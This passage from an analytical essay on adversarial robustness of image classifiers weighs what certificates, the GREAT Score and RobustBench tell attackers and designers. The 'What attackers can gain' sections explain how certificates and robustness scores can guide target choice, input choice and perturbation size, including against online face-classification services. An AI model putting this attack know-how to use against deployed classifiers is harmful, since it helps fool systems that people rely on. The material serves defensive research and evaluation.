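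Ghiasi and colleagues write that the manipulated images have larger radii on average, but this is true only of CIFAR-10 and the lowest noise level on ImageNet. At the two higher noise levels on ImageNet, a small radius would be some evidence of manipulation, though the radii of manipulated and unmanipulated images overlap considerably. They tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes on ImageNet, so a more thorough search might have found larger radii.

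The problem extends beyond smoothing to networks whose certificates come from calculating, layer by layer, how far a perturbation can shift the scores. In an attack on nine small CIFAR-10 networks, with a limit of 8 steps per value, the networks mislabelled and certified 33 percent of the manipulated images on average, while they correctly labelled and certified only 28 percent of the natural ones.

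Cullen and colleagues state as a theorem that the existence of a certificate gives no information about whether someone has attacked the input. Their example is a classifier that returns the same class for every input, which earns a certificate everywhere but is almost useless. Researchers rarely run into this problem because they know the true labels of their test images and count a certificate only when the predicted label is right. An operator who receives a new image does not know its true label. If the image is an adversarial example, the certified radius may be a lower bound on the distance back to the correct class. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) adds that attackers can use certificates to find smaller perturbations that change the classifier's decision.

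Cullen and colleagues consider the objection that an incomplete guarantee is still better than none. The objection has merit, because if the classifier labels the original image correctly and certifies it, the attacker has to make a change larger than the certified radius, which rules out the smallest attacks. Cullen and colleagues reply that the word "guarantee" may lead operators to neglect other defences and so produce "security theater". This is plausible, but they offer no evidence that operators behave this way, and they call for research on how users understand certificates.

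Certificates can also be false. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler et al., 2025) describes an error in an earlier certification program. If all classes had the same score for an input, the program certified that input at every radius. The margin at such an input is zero, so the smallest change can alter the decision. Tobler and colleagues confirmed that someone who knows the weights can find such inputs for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of clothing images. The error was in the code, so the mathematics behind the program did not prevent it.

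### Checks a user can run

A user can start by varying the noise level. Levene and Harris do this with "robustness curves". They raise the standard deviation of the noise, measured relative to the spread of each input feature, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They then fit a growth curve to find the range in which the network's error rises slowly. For a classifier, the user can plot the estimator's failure probability beside the one from plain sampling. Failures are common at high noise levels, so plain sampling needs only a few hundred noisy copies per level. If the two curves separate, the estimator is no longer valid at that level. This comparison would show that the linear formula fails for the curved margin in 100 dimensions.

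Agreement at high noise is weaker evidence that an estimator is accurate at low noise. A small failing region close to the input can account for nearly all failures at low noise, but at high noise the many failures further away hide it. The check can also raise a false alarm, because an estimator that is inaccurate at high noise may be accurate at the noise level the user cares about.

Where feasible, the user should compare the estimate with plain sampling at the intended noise level and calculate an exact interval. Anderson and Sojoudi checked their certificates this way, using over 48,000 fresh noisy inputs per estimate, and every result met the guaranteed level. The check misses failures too rare to appear in the sample, and it does not test other kinds of noise.

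A strong attack can disprove a certificate, just as it can disprove an estimated distance. If the attack changes the classifier's decision even once inside the certified radius, the certificate is false, whether because of bad luck in sampling or an error in the code. For a smoothed classifier, the user has to attack the smoothed version and take enough samples to confirm that its decision changed.

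An unsuccessful attack does not prove that a network is robust. As Mu and Lim explain, the share of inputs that survive an attack is only an upper bound on the share that are robust, and it depends on the attack. The attack may have failed because the network was trained against it or because of gradient masking. A successful attack does not rule out a low probability of failure under random noise, because it may find a perturbation that such noise almost never produces.

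None of these checks can detect a spoofed certificate. The classifier gives the same wrong label throughout the certified region, so random noise and small attacks will usually leave the decision unchanged, just as they would for a correctly labelled image. To find the error, the user needs independent evidence about the label, such as a person's judgement or a reading from a different sensor.

The user should report "unknown" when the evidence does not show whether the failure probability is below or above the tolerance. Mu and Lim's method allows for this by testing for both. With 300 copies, a tolerance of 1 percent and a 5 percent error rate for each test, no failures is a pass, one to six is unknown, and seven or more is a fail.

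An estimate should also be marked as unknown when different checks disagree. Suppose an estimator returns a failure probability of one in a million for noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, but an attack finds a failure at distance 1, only two standard deviations away. If the decision boundary there were flat, the failure probability would be 2.3 percent, and about 230 of 10,000 noisy copies would fail. If the user tests 10,000 copies and none fail, the failing region must be small or thin, but its probability could still be one in a million or a hundred times higher. The user can report that the minimum adversarial distance is at most 1 and that the failure probability is below 3 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence, but should mark the estimate of one in a million as unknown. Comparing checks does not help if they all miss the same failure, such as one in a region that noise rarely reaches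 and gradients do not reveal.

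## What attackers can gain from robustness estimates

A robustness estimate can help an attacker decide which classifier to target, which input to alter, how far to alter it and when to give up. Its value depends on the attacker's access and on how much work it saves compared with simply running an attack.

### Choosing a classifier

An attacker who can choose among several targets wants the weakest one, as when a fraudster needs any one of ten identity checks to accept a false photograph. Someone who wants to get past one particular company's spam filter gains nothing from a comparison of filters.

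Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, propose a score that lets an outsider compare classifiers without attacking them. A generative model, which is a network that turns random numbers into realistic images, first produces images of known classes, usually 500 of them. The classifier then gives each class a score between 0 and 1 for every image, and the image receives the value

√(π/2) × max( score of the correct class − highest score of any other class, 0 )

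The constant √(π/2) is about 1.25. If the correct class scores 0.9 and the next-highest class scores 0.1, the image's value is 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.0. A misclassified image gets zero. The GREAT Score is the average over all images, so it lies between 0 and 1.25.

The method needs one query per image and no gradients, but the classifier has to return its scores, not just its decision. At the speeds Li and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 networks, the method would take 4 to 19 seconds for 500 images, while AutoAttack, a widely used set of strong attacks, would take between half an hour and eight and a half hours.

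### What the score guarantees

Li and colleagues present the value for each image as a certified lower bound on its minimum adversarial distance, and the GREAT Score as a certified lower bound on the average distance. Their argument starts from a sound result about functions with values between 0 and 1. Averaging such a function over standard Gaussian noise gives a value that changes by at most √(2/π), or about 0.80, per unit of distance the input moves. An average margin of 0.8 would therefore stay positive under any shift shorter than 0.8/0.80 = 1.0.

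The result does not apply here because the Gaussian noise goes into the generator, while the attacker alters the finished image. Even if it did, it would cover only the average margin when the same perturbation shifts every image, and an attacker can choose a different perturbation for each image.

The bound can therefore fail. Multiplying a classifier's raw scores by a large constant raises its GREAT Score, just as it raises softmax confidence, without making the classifier more robust. For example, if a classifier labels all the generated images correctly and their minimum adversarial distances average 0.1, a large enough constant raises its GREAT Score to almost 1.25, so the "certified" bound is about twelve times the true average.

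On the 17 CIFAR-10 networks that Li and colleagues tested, the scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.58 and stayed below the average distances that an attack found, which ranged from 1.08 to 1.94. But Li and colleagues left out every network with zero accuracy under attack, so the test provides little evidence about the fragile networks that an attacker hopes to find.

A second theorem concerns the number of images. It guarantees that the sample average is within ε of the true average, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of images n satisfies

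n ≥ 32e × ln(2/δ) / ε²

where e is about 2.718. For 500 images and 95 percent confidence, this gives ε = 0.80. The proof also omits the factor of 1.25, so the correct figure for the score is about 1.0, on a scale that ends at 1.25. The theorem is needlessly loose. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result for averages of bounded quantities, gives an error of at most 0.08 for the same sample. Neither figure covers the difference between generated and real images.

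The GREAT Score also applies only to Euclidean distances, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Like a Euclidean certificate, even a perfect score would give little assurance against attackers who change every pixel slightly, rotate the photograph or cover part of it.

### Agreement with RobustBench

An attacker choosing between targets needs only a correct ranking of their robustness. Li and colleagues compared their ranking with RobustBench's, a public benchmark that ranks networks by accuracy under AutoAttack. They report a rank correlation of 0.66 for the 17 CIFAR-10 networks, though their published scores give 0.62. Those scores order 100 of the 136 pairs of networks the same way RobustBench does.

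The weakest network on RobustBench also has the lowest GREAT Score. But the network ranked thirteenth on RobustBench has the second-highest GREAT Score, so an attacker who chose targets by GREAT Score would have passed over one of the easier ones.

Li and colleagues raise the correlation to 0.90 by calibrating the scores. They attack every generated image on every network, then adjust how the raw scores are converted to numbers between 0 and 1 so that the ranking matches the distances the attack found. They also tried four types of conversion and kept the one that agreed best, which makes 0.90 somewhat optimistic. Calibration is of little use to an outsider because it requires the raw scores, and an attacker who has already attacked every network can rank them without the GREAT Score.

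The estimates depend heavily on how a classifier's raw scores are converted to confidences. With softmax confidences, the correlation with RobustBench was −0.50 even after calibration, so an attacker who relied on them would have tended to choose the stronger networks. Many services return softmax confidences. Taking their logarithms recovers the differences between the raw scores but not the scores' absolute level, which the better conversions need.

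On ImageNet, Li and colleagues used softmax and found a correlation of 0.8 (a caption lists 0.9, but the published scores yield 0.8). This is weak evidence because it covers only five networks, and a random order would do at least as well about 7 percent of the time. In addition, the RobustBench ranking for ImageNet measures changes in the maximum norm, not the Euclidean norm.

### Ranking online services

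Li and colleagues also scored six online services that classify faces as male or female. They generated 500 faces for each of four groups and took the correct labels from another classifier.

| Service | Old | Young | With glasses | Without glasses | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 1.10 | 1.03 | 0.93 | 1.13 | 1.05 |
| ARSA | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 1.08 | 0.95 |
| Luxand | 1.09 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 1.01 | 0.94 |
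| DeepFace | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| BetaFace | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Inferdo | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

An attacker who trusted this table would target Inferdo with a photograph of someone in glasses. Nobody has shown that this would work. Li and colleagues attacked only DeepFace, so they did not test whether the ranking of the six services is right. Each service converts its raw scores in its own way, so a service may get a low GREAT Score simply because it reports lower confidences.

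The attack on DeepFace used at most 100 queries per image and no gradients. DeepFace stayed correct on 89 percent of faces without glasses and 66 percent of those with glasses, and on 84 percent of old faces and 73 percent of young ones. Both times, the group with the higher GREAT Score also had the higher accuracy under attack. This is some evidence that the score can help identify groups on which a service is less robust. But the score and the accuracy under attack also fall when a service makes more mistakes on unaltered faces, and the comparison does not separate these mistakes from successful attacks. Glasses may also make the generated faces less realistic or the borrowed labels less reliable.

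If outsiders can rank services this way, a service is unlikely to notice. The queries are ordinary requests about ordinary-looking faces, and two thousand of them could come from a new customer trying out the product. The attacker does not need to collect photographs. A customer or regulator can also run the same test, which is the use Li and colleagues have in mind. They write that they foresee no negative impact, but this overlooks attackers who can choose among targets. The weaknesses of the ranking do limit what such attackers gain.

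Generated images can mislead an attacker as well as an auditor. All 17 CIFAR-10 networks were more accurate under AutoAttack on generated images than on the real test images, by 5 to 14 percentage points. The networks' rankings on the two sets of images had a correlation of only 0.73. Part of the disagreement is sampling error from using only 500 generated images. Training may explain another part, because the two best networks on generated images were trained on synthetic images. An attacker could mistake the effect of that training for robustness and avoid a service that is weak on real photographs.

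The GREAT Score itself was less sensitive to the change of images. When Li and colleagues recalculated it on 500 real test images, no network's score rose and most fell, but the two rankings of the networks had a correlation of 0.97. However, the generator was trained on the same image collection as the networks. An attacker who uses a generator of studio portraits to assess a service that mostly receives blurred phone pictures cannot assume that the rankings would agree as closely.

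### Choosing an input

An attacker can avoid some failed attempts by using robustness estimates to rank inputs by vulnerability. Suppose an attack takes 100 queries and succeeds on one input in ten. An attacker who tries inputs at random needs about 1,000 queries for the first success. Ranking 100 inputs by margin takes 100 queries. If the ranking is perfect, attacking the weakest input succeeds after another 100 queries, for a total of 200. If the ranking is no better than chance, the attacker has wasted the 100 queries used to produce it.

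This saving requires a classifier that returns scores and an attacker who can choose between inputs. A spammer has that choice because they can write the same message in many ways. A thief who wants a camera to misidentify one particular face is limited to photographs of that face, though there may be many of them.

An attacker cannot always find the weakest input by looking for the smallest certificate. *Et Tu Certifications* finds that the gap between the certified radius and the distance of a successful attack, as a percentage of the radius, grows as the classifier's predictions on noisy copies of an input agree less. Inputs with the least agreement also have the smallest certificates, so a small certificate can mean that the classifier is weak at that input or only that the proof is weak.

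### Choosing the size of the perturbation

An attacker needs a perturbation large enough to change the classifier's output but not so large that it may attract attention. A robustness certificate narrows the range to search, because the attacker can skip any perturbation smaller than the certified radius.

The certificate also helps the attacker after an attack succeeds. The altered image usually has a certified radius of its own, so the attacker can move it back towards the original by up to that distance and is guaranteed to still fool the classifier. *Et Tu Certifications* describes a Certification Aware Attack that uses certificates both before and after the classifier is fooled.

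The researchers tested the attack on ResNet-18 classifiers for handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, smoothed with noise of standard deviation σ. The closest competitor was projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that repeatedly steps along the gradient. The table shows the share of images on which each attack succeeded and the median Euclidean size of its successful perturbations.

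| Images | σ | Success, certificate-guided | Success, PGD | Size, certificate-guided | Size, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 90% | 91% | 2.02 | 2.17 |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 97% | 99% | 2.23 | 2.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91% | 92% | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 96% | 99% | 1.26 | 1.46 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 63% | 82% | 1.14 | 2.05 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 52% | 91% | 1.43 | 3.42 |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the perturbations were 7 to 15 percent smaller at nearly equal success rates. The apparent gain on ImageNet is much larger, but the comparison is unfair because the medians cover only successful attacks, and the certificate-guided attack failed on many images where PGD succeeded. If these were the harder images, leaving them out makes the median smaller. The researchers also tuned their own attack on 500 ImageNet images but PGD on only 50, because it took so long.

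The cleanest comparison uses a CIFAR-10 network trained to produce large certificates. At σ = 0.25, both attacks succeeded on every image, but the median perturbation from the certificate-guided attack was 19 percent smaller (0.83 against 1.03). The certificate-guided attack was also faster, taking about 5 seconds per ImageNet image compared with 50 for PGD.

Part of this gain may come from shrinking perturbations that already work, which an attacker can do without certificates by trying smaller ones and checking whether the label stays wrong. PGD takes steps of a fixed length and does not shrink a perturbation once it has worked. The main comparison does not include a version of PGD that does, so it does not show how much the certificates contribute.

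The attacker's assumed access matters more for judging the risk. In the experiments, the attacker knows σ and can calculate gradients through the smoothed classifier. Such attackers can also calculate the certificates by running the classifier on noisy copies of an input, so publishing the certificates gives them no new information. An outsider who sees only published certificates would gain new information, but would have to estimate the gradients or train a substitute model, and the paper does not test such an attack. It does show that overestimating σ by 50 percent can still lead to smaller perturbations under some conditions.

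The risk also depends on how much is published. A company that prints a certified radius beside one example reveals only a single lower bound, but a service that returns a radius with every answer lets an outsider track how it changes from one altered image to the next. Even if the service omits the radius, anyone who knows σ can calculate it if the service reports how often each class won among the noisy copies. *Et Tu Certifications* therefore recommends releasing only the predicted class.

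### Deciding when to stop

An attack that has not worked yet may be close to success or may be hopeless, and a certificate can show when it is hopeless. If people would notice any change larger than 1.5 and the certified radius is 1.8, they would notice any change that fools the classifier, so the attacker is better off trying another input.

An attacker who makes random attempts needs to know the classifier's failure probability. Suppose an attempt costs a tenth of a cent and a success is worth 100 dollars. Attacking is then profitable if more than one attempt in 100,000 succeeds. The linear classifier has a failure probability of 3 in 100,000, so each attempt earns on average about three times what it costs. But half of all two-particle runs of the Last Particle algorithm estimate this probability at 5 × 10⁻⁷ or less, and an attacker who believed such an estimate would give up on a profitable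 target.

An overestimate of robustness can protect a weak classifier for a while by discouraging attackers. Designers cannot count on this, because an attacker who has never seen the estimate will try anyway. An attacker misled by the estimate misses one opportunity, but a designer who trusts it may leave the weakness in place for as long as the classifier is in use.

Some estimates come too late to help with the attacker's decision. With plain sampling, every noisy copy of an input is itself an attempt to fool the classifier, so the attacker has already succeeded about 100 times by the time the estimate is accurate to within 10 percent. Importance sampling guided by an attack can't start until an attack has succeeded.

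### Estimates compared with attack software

Attackers can find out whether a classifier is weak without an estimator, because software that attacks classifiers is freely available. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023), which studies attacks that carry over from one model to another, lists Torchattacks, a public collection of attacks for the PyTorch library, and the Square Attack, which needs only queries to the classifier. Li and colleagues used the Square Attack on DeepFace. The certificate-guided attack is also public.

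The DeepFace results allow a rough comparison between estimating robustness and attacking directly. An attacker who sends 500 queries to estimate a GREAT Score learns that one service is probably weaker than another. With up to 1,000 queries, the same attacker could run the Square Attack on ten faces. Given the measured success rates, there is a 69 to 98 percent chance, depending on the group, that the service would misclassify at least one of the ten. Some of these errors would have occurred without an attack, but the attacker would have images that fool the service, which are more useful than a ranking.

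A robustness estimate is more attractive to attackers when attack queries could expose them. A long series of nearly identical images may alert the operator, but 500 different faces probably will not. An outsider therefore benefits mainly from a lower chance of detection.

For an attacker with a copy of the model, a robustness estimate saves only computing time, and perhaps not much of it. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis from Umeå University, Meyers (2025) reports that attackers can often find adversarial examples in linear time, while the time designers need grows faster, as a polynomial. In another of the thesis's studies, attackers could compromise models that cost several dollars to train for "mere pennies". An estimator that cut that attack cost by 90 percent would save only pennies.

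These results support the view that attackers have a computational advantage with or without robustness estimates, but they do not show that the advantage is decisive. An attacker has to run an evasion attack for each new input, while a designer can train a model once and use it on millions of inputs. Training costs also vary enormously, and models that cost a few dollars to train are at the low end. Meyers adds that common robustness metrics are poor indicators of how models perform against real adversaries. If so, they are also a poor basis for choosing targets.

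### What real attackers do

Researchers have shown that an outsider can score the robustness of online services and that certificates can guide an attack. There is no good evidence that criminals or spies do either.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, reviewed eight cases that others have described as real-world attacks on machine learning. They took most from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and left out cases that lacked detailed references or relied on human effort alone. They mention no robustness estimate in their accounts of the eight cases.

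Several of the cases were academic demonstrations, such as a printed patch on a hat that interferes with face recognition, or a sound that fools a speaker-verification system under controlled conditions. The clearest case of criminal harm was a fraud against a Chinese government tax office. The attackers stole photographs, used deepfakes to imitate live faces and obtained $77 million with false invoices. They impersonated people whom the system was supposed to accept, so they did not need to know how small a perturbation would change its decision.

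The antivirus product Cylance contained a list of trusted material. People who reverse-engineered the product could add strings from that list to malicious files, which it then classified as harmless. Proofpoint's spam filter put information about its assessments into the emails it processed. Outsiders used this metadata to build a copy of the model, attacked the copy, and then used the same attack on the original. Raff and colleagues classify both cases as vulnerabilities that a third party disclosed to the company, not as confirmed crimes. The Proofpoint case shows that information about a classifier's decisions can help an attacker, but not that an estimate of its robustness would have helped further.

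Other work reaches similar conclusions about attack methods. Apruzzese and colleagues, who wrote "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", could not identify a single attacker who had used gradients to craft a real-world attack, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023). *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion detection systems. It describes blind changes as the most practical attack on these systems because they require no knowledge of the model and no queries.

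*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that attackers who avoid gradients might use fuzzing, which means trying many random changes and observing the results. It models such an attacker as making random changes to a file and keeping the most promising version. Estimators that need gradients, such as CLEVER or the Taylor estimator, are of no direct use to this attacker, but a margin is useful because it shows which of two failed versions came closer to succeeding.

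Real attackers also face different constraints from those in most experiments. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) points out that they have to get through a whole system, not just one model, that they usually have black-box access, and that they don't need to keep their changes imperceptible. This last difference makes certificate-guided attacks in particular less useful, because a perturbation that is 10 or 20 percent smaller helps only if the larger one would have exposed the attacker.

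Attackers often have easier options than adversarial examples, which *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) finds are not their only method. Raff and colleagues give the example of "packing", which uses ready-made tools to disguise the contents of malicious software and get it past antivirus programs without any machine learning. Similarly, someone who can secretly alter a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis could more easily alter the patient's record.

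This evidence has gaps. Successful attackers have no reason to publish their methods, and a file that evades a detector does not show whether its maker used gradients, a robustness estimate or luck. The 2026 statement on intrusion detection relies on the earlier study by Apruzzese and colleagues, so it is not independent confirmation. Raff and colleagues put the probability of white-box evasion attacks at about zero for a typical company, but they say this is their own judgement. They base it partly on how much information such an attack requires, which a leak or theft can supply at once.

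Raff and colleagues expect that as companies improve their ordinary security, attacking the model itself will eventually become the easiest route. They advise governments, banks and companies whose models go into other companies' products to prepare for this now.

Robustness estimates could matter more to the attackers that these organisations face, who may have stolen weights or a product they can take apart. An attacker with the weights can run any estimator in private, as often as necessary. The same attacker can also run any attack in private, so an estimate is useful only if it saves enough computing time to justify the effort. This is most likely when there are many models or a very large number of inputs to search, and when each attack is slow. An attacker without the weights might run the estimator on a substitute model, but the result may not apply to the real one. In a study that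 Raff and colleagues cite, attacks based on imperfect knowledge of the model succeeded at most 33 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for attacks based on full knowledge.

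## What designers can gain from robustness estimates

An attacker has to take a classifier as it is, but a designer can change it. Robustness estimates can therefore help designers more than attackers, if the estimates show what to change and the change makes the classifier more robust. Designers can often learn from an estimate what to change, but finding a change that improves robustness is harder.

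### The design loop

Designers can use robustness estimates in a loop:

1. Estimate the robustness of the classifier's decisions on a large set of inputs.
2. Find the inputs or classes with the lowest estimates, and look for what they have in common.
3. Change the training data or the training method. If the weak images have low contrast, for example, the designer can add more images of that kind.
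4. Estimate again, with fresh inputs and a different estimator.

Testing on fresh inputs matters because robustness to attacks often does not carry over to images the network has not seen. In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network that stayed correct under attack on 67 percent of its training images but only 40 percent of the test images. It also helps to test with a different estimator, because every estimator misses some failures, and retraining can remove the failures that one estimator detects while leaving or creating others.

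Designers have several advantages over outsiders. They have the network's gradients, which an outsider would need thousands of queries per image to estimate. They also have the training data, can send as many queries as they like without arousing suspicion, and can retrain the network.

Designers are at a disadvantage because, as Cullen and colleagues point out, an attacker needs only one working adversarial example, while a defender ideally has to prevent them all. Suppose a classifier has 100 weaknesses and a test has a 95 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that the designer finds all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent. An attacker with the same test would almost certainly find at least one. To give the designer a 90 percent chance of finding them all, the test would need about a 99.9 percent chance of detecting each weakness. Designers therefore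 need more reliable estimates than attackers do.

### Training on noisy inputs

If the danger is random noise, the repair can be simple. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low confidence. Wang and colleagues' statistically robust training also averages the loss over noise:

objective = average over images of ( average over noisy copies of the image of ( loss on the noisy copy ) )

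Each time an image comes up in training, the program adds fresh noise to it and trains on the noisy copy instead of the original. This takes almost no more computation than ordinary training.

One noisy copy per image can be enough to estimate the objective, even though plain sampling can need 10,000 copies to estimate the failure probability at a single image. The objective is an average over the whole training set, so errors at individual images largely cancel out. Images that almost never fail contribute very little to the average, so their failure probabilities don't need to be estimated precisely. Suppose that 2 percent of 100,000 images fail on half of their noisy copies and the rest fail on one copy in a million. The average failure probability is 1 percent, and one copy per image estimates it with a standard error of about 0.02 percentage points.

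For the same reason, the method does little to make rare failures rarer. A designer who needs a failure probability of 10⁻¹² at a particular input still has to simulate rare failures there.

Wang and colleagues compared noise training with ordinary training and with adversarial training, which trains the network on an attacked version of each training image. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images. The noise changes each colour value by a random amount up to a limit, given here on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

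| Test | Ordinary training | Noise training, 8 steps | Noise training, 25 steps | Adversarial training, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 92.9% | 92.2% | 87.9% | 88.1% |
| Noise up to 8 steps | 89.4% | 92.4% | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| Noise up to about 25 steps | 57.6% | 76.0% | 89.9% | 86.1% |
| Attack up to 8 steps | 0.0% | 0.2% | 3.0% | 40.1% |

Training with strong noise raised accuracy under that noise from 58 to 90 percent but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 5 points. Noise training beat adversarial training by about 4 points when the training noise matched the test noise, and adversarial training took about six times as long. The match need not be exact, since on handwritten digits a network trained on noise with occasional very large values also performed reasonably well under noise of limited size.

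However, noise training was almost useless against the attack. A designer who retrains on noise and tests only with noise will see a real improvement but learn nothing about security. Wang and colleagues say explicitly that their method complements adversarial training and does not replace it.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Researchers who test their own defences against attacks tend to overestimate them, because a weak or badly tuned attack makes any network look robust. AutoAttack reduces this problem by running the same four attacks on every network, with no settings to tune. Each attack runs only on the images that the previous ones failed to change:

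- a gradient attack that increases the ordinary training loss and adjusts its own step size
- the same attack with a loss based on the margin, designed so that multiplying all scores by a constant makes no difference
- an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation leading to a chosen wrong class
- the Square Attack, which can succeed where gradients are useless

The estimate of the network's robust accuracy is the share of images it still classifies correctly after all four attacks. Like any estimate based on attacks, it is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

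*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard based on this test, and it provides many of the networks for others to use. It excludes networks that have zero gradients, make random choices or solve an optimisation problem for each input, because these features often hinder attacks without making the network much more robust. It also flags results that may be unreliable and accepts lower scores from "adaptive" attacks, which researchers tailor to a particular defence.

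The main CIFAR-10 leaderboard allows changes of up to 8 steps per colour value. The table shows the best entry from each year with a new record, as listed by RobustBench in April 2026.

| Year | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 92.2% | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

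The best score rose by about 30 points in six years, and half of that gain came in the first year. No entry had beaten the 2024 record by April 2026. The best RobustBench score on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, was only 42.7 percent.

Measurement may not have caused this rise, because networks and training sets also grew. The 2024 record holder was trained on 300 million synthetic images. The benefit of a shared test is clearer at the bottom of the leaderboard, where three networks published as defences in 2019 and 2020 score below 0.3 percent. Designers who check the leaderboard can avoid adopting a defence that doesn't work.

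The 2024 record is also the best evidence that estimates can guide design. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks of eight sizes on synthetic images of varying number and quality, measured how each performed under attack, and fitted the formula

loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

where N is the number of weights in the network and D the number of training images. The other letters are fitted constants, and B and E also depend on the quality of the images. The formula predicts which combination of N and D gives the most robustness for a given amount of computation. With its help, Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous record using 20 percent less computation for training and 70 percent less for running the network. They then set the current record with a larger training run.

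This work used a 40-step gradient attack to compare many networks and AutoAttack to check the results. The gradient attack gives accuracies about one point higher than AutoAttack's but takes far less computation. An estimator with a small, consistent error is good enough for choosing between designs if a stronger test follows.

### Higher scores without better classifiers

A repair can raise a network's score without making the network more robust. MeanSparse, an operation that designers add to a trained network, suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. RobustBench lists the scores of three networks with MeanSparse on the same leaderboards as those of the original networks.

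| Network | Original | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2024 record holder | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2023 record holder | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, record holder | 42.7% | 44.8% | 42.3% |

AutoAttack showed a gain of 1 to 2 points each time. Under the adaptive attack, which used BPDA to get useful gradients through the added operation, all three networks scored slightly below their original results. The repair may have been made in good faith, but it weakened the test as well as the adversarial examples. The mistake can also spread to later work, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists the first of these networks as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with the AutoAttack score of 75.28 percent.

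The risk is greater when designers train directly on an estimate. For instance, a network trained to improve the Taylor estimate can become flat at each training image, where the estimator takes its gradient, but stay steep a short distance away. Networks trained on one-step attacks can have a similar problem, gradient masking.

Experiments in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) show that a fast training method can fail suddenly as the perturbation size increases. On CIFAR-100, networks trained with N-FGSM, a fast method that uses one-step attacks, had 10.3 percent accuracy under AutoAttack at the third of four perturbation sizes, close to the 10.9 percent from ten-step training. At the largest size, N-FGSM's accuracy was zero, while ten-step training gave 4.1 percent.

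### The cost in accuracy and computation

Even a real gain in robustness may not be worth having if the network makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench with ordinary ones. Where figures for exactly the same network design were available, the robust networks were on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images, depending on the image collection and the type of perturbation.

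The loss of accuracy that comes with robustness depends on which networks are compared. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.7 percent accuracy on unaltered images, about 6 points below the best ordinary network but only 1 point below the ordinary network that RobustBench uses as a reference. The smaller gap somewhat understates the loss, because the leading robust networks are larger and many of them were trained on millions of additional images.

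Whether robustness is worth the loss of accuracy depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose a designer must choose between an ordinary network that is 99.5 percent accurate but fails under every attack, and the RobustBench record holder, which is 93.7 percent accurate on unaltered images and 73.7 percent accurate under attack. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the robust network is better only when more than about 7 percent of inputs are attacks. If a mistake under attack is a hundred times as harmful as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about one input in 1,300. Spam filters may well be attacked that often, unlike programs that sort a family's holiday photographs.

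In some uses, lost accuracy is itself a security problem. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of an antivirus system that has to keep up with new malware. Hardening the system against deception stops it from using some of the patterns that reveal malware, so it becomes worse at detecting new threats. CSET concludes that defenders need tools to measure both accuracy and robustness, and should combine several systems, including some that do not use machine learning.

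Retraining also takes far more computation than estimating robustness. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a training step with the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, and their record-holding network took over 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. Faster estimates don't reduce this computation, so they help most when the designer has many candidate networks to compare or can fix the problem without retraining, for example by choosing a different network or sending doubtful inputs to a person.

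### Weaknesses with no known repair

Sometimes an estimate reveals a weakness that nobody knows how to remove. Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90 percent, however large the network and the training set. Reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90 percent, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, about a billion times as many as their record-setting network used. These figures are extrapolated far beyond the networks they trained, and better training methods could change them.

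People score only 90 percent because some attacks alter the image so much that its original label no longer fits. In a small study with human volunteers, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that this happens to about a tenth of attacked images. A network that doesn't give such an image its original label may not need repair. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that changes of 8 steps are so large that even simple detection programs catch nearly all of them. This objection is weaker if attackers adapt their changes to avoid the detector. But both findings suggest that designers should not treat a higher score on this benchmark as a goal in itself.

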